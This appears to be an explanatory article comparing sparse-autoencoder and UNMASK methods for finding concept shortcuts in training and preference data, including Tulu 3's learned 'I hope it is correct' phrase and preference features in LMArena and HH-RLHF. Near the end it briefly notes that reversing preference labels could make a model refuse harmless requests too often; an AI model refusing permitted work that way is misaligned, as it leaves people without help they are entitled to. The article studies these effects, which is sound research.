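The autoencoder method also recovered the links in the larger test, but the comparison favors it somewhat. The language model could give only ten answers per batch, while the autoencoder produced a longer list of pairs, which the researchers searched for keywords related to the links they had planted. They also mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from 2025, so a leading model from late 2026 might do better.

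On 5,000 texts from CivilComments, the method linked offensive language to race, religion and gender. UNMASK's search had missed the terms for men and women. In the Pile, the method linked questions and answers to software, and biographies to lists of categories. These links reflect two of the Pile's main sources, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia.

### "I hope it is correct"

Jiang and colleagues also searched for correlations in the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In a sample of 10,000 prompts and responses, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompt were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the response. The matching texts showed that this was because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers had not found this link with the language model they used for comparison.

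They then tested whether Tulu 3 had learned the habit and what triggered it. They compared prompts whose answers contained the phrase with other prompts, identified five possible triggers, and wrote new prompts that varied them. Tulu 3 tended to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, sometimes even when the problem was about coding. Meta's own fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B never used it.

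The phrase is harmless, and it got into the data because someone had told the model that wrote the answers to include it. But the case is a good example of a shortcut based on concepts. "A problem about a character" can be worded in many ways, so a search for single words would probably not have found it. The new prompts also provide evidence that the model relies on these features, because changing the features changed its output.

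### Concepts in people's preferences

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to seven datasets of human preferences, where people had chosen between two answers to the same prompt. They converted each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small autoencoder on the differences. It had 32 features per dataset, with about four active for each pair.

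GPT-5 named each feature after reading five pairs in which it was strongly active. To check the name, a smaller model read up to 300 other pairs and used only the name to decide which answer in each pair had more of the feature. The researchers discarded the name if these decisions didn't correlate significantly with the feature's values. This test catches names that are wrong, but a name can pass and still describe only part of what activates the feature.

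They then estimated how each feature relates to people's choices:

$$P(\text{first answer chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in length between the answers, and $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ are fitted parameters. Including length prevents a feature from looking important just because it is correlated with longer answers. The table gives some of the results as changes in how often people chose an answer.

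| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Slang or informal language | +7 points |

The result for sustainability could easily become a concept shortcut. The examples suggest that people rejected these answers because sustainability had nothing to do with their questions. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model trained on this data might learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, including in answers to questions about the environment.

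The named features captured much of what makes people's choices predictable. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, predictions based on them scored 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that read the full text. The gap may reflect preferences that the features didn't capture. Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems.

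In LMArena, the pairs with the strongest refusal feature often matched a proper refusal of a harmful request with an unsafe answer, and people usually chose the unsafe answer. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 strongest cases and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), with no clear loss on the other parts.

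This shows that these examples strongly affected what the reward model learned. It doesn't isolate the concept of refusal, because the examples also have other things in common, such as harmful requests. Reversing the choices also does more than balance the data, because it teaches the opposite preference. This could make a model refuse too often if the selected examples included harmless requests.

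### Using both approaches on the food shortcut

An autoencoder could make a food shortcut much easier to detect than separate words do. In the earlier calculation with 200 food terms, a typical term was only 1.3 standard errors from chance, while the whole concept was 17.9. A single feature that detected all the terms would therefore far exceed the threshold of about 5 standard errors needed to correct for testing 61,521 features. Feature absorption could weaken this advantage by splitting food among features for seafood, desserts and praise for meals.

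UNMASK would be better for the word-overlap rule. A line of code can compare two sentences directly, but a list of the concepts in a text doesn't record how many words the sentences share. Each approach covers some shortcuts that the other would probably miss.

An autoencoder can find only the concepts it has learned, and it may miss the ones that matter most. Jiang and colleagues note that Goodfire, the company that made their autoencoder, had removed many harmful features, which may explain why about 4,000 features had no name. Their method also produces about 1.9 billion candidate pairs from the 61,521 named features, far more than anyone could check, so a developer still has to choose cutoffs and read examples.

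Errors in a name are easier to spot when code defines the name. Anyone can read the 21 words in UNMASK's test for negation and notice that "nobody" is missing, whereas a feature's name is only a guess based on examples. Jiang and colleagues found pairs of features that seemed to link two different concepts but responded to the same words under different names. People also misname features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), machine learning researchers often named features after a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns.

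UNMASK also tests reliance itself, while Jiang and colleagues had to design a separate experiment for Tulu 3. Their features came from Llama 3.3 70B, which only processed the data, so a "food" feature would show that the reviews mention food but not that the developer's classifier uses it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) comes closer by taking features from the reward model's own activations. But it sorts them by their correlation with human preferences, which doesn't show how changing a concept would change the score.

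A developer could combine the two approaches by using an autoencoder to suggest "food" as a possible shortcut and edited reviews to test it. The edits would need a better check than a list of dishes, such as having a person or a second language model read each review to confirm that it no longer mentions food but still expresses the opinion.
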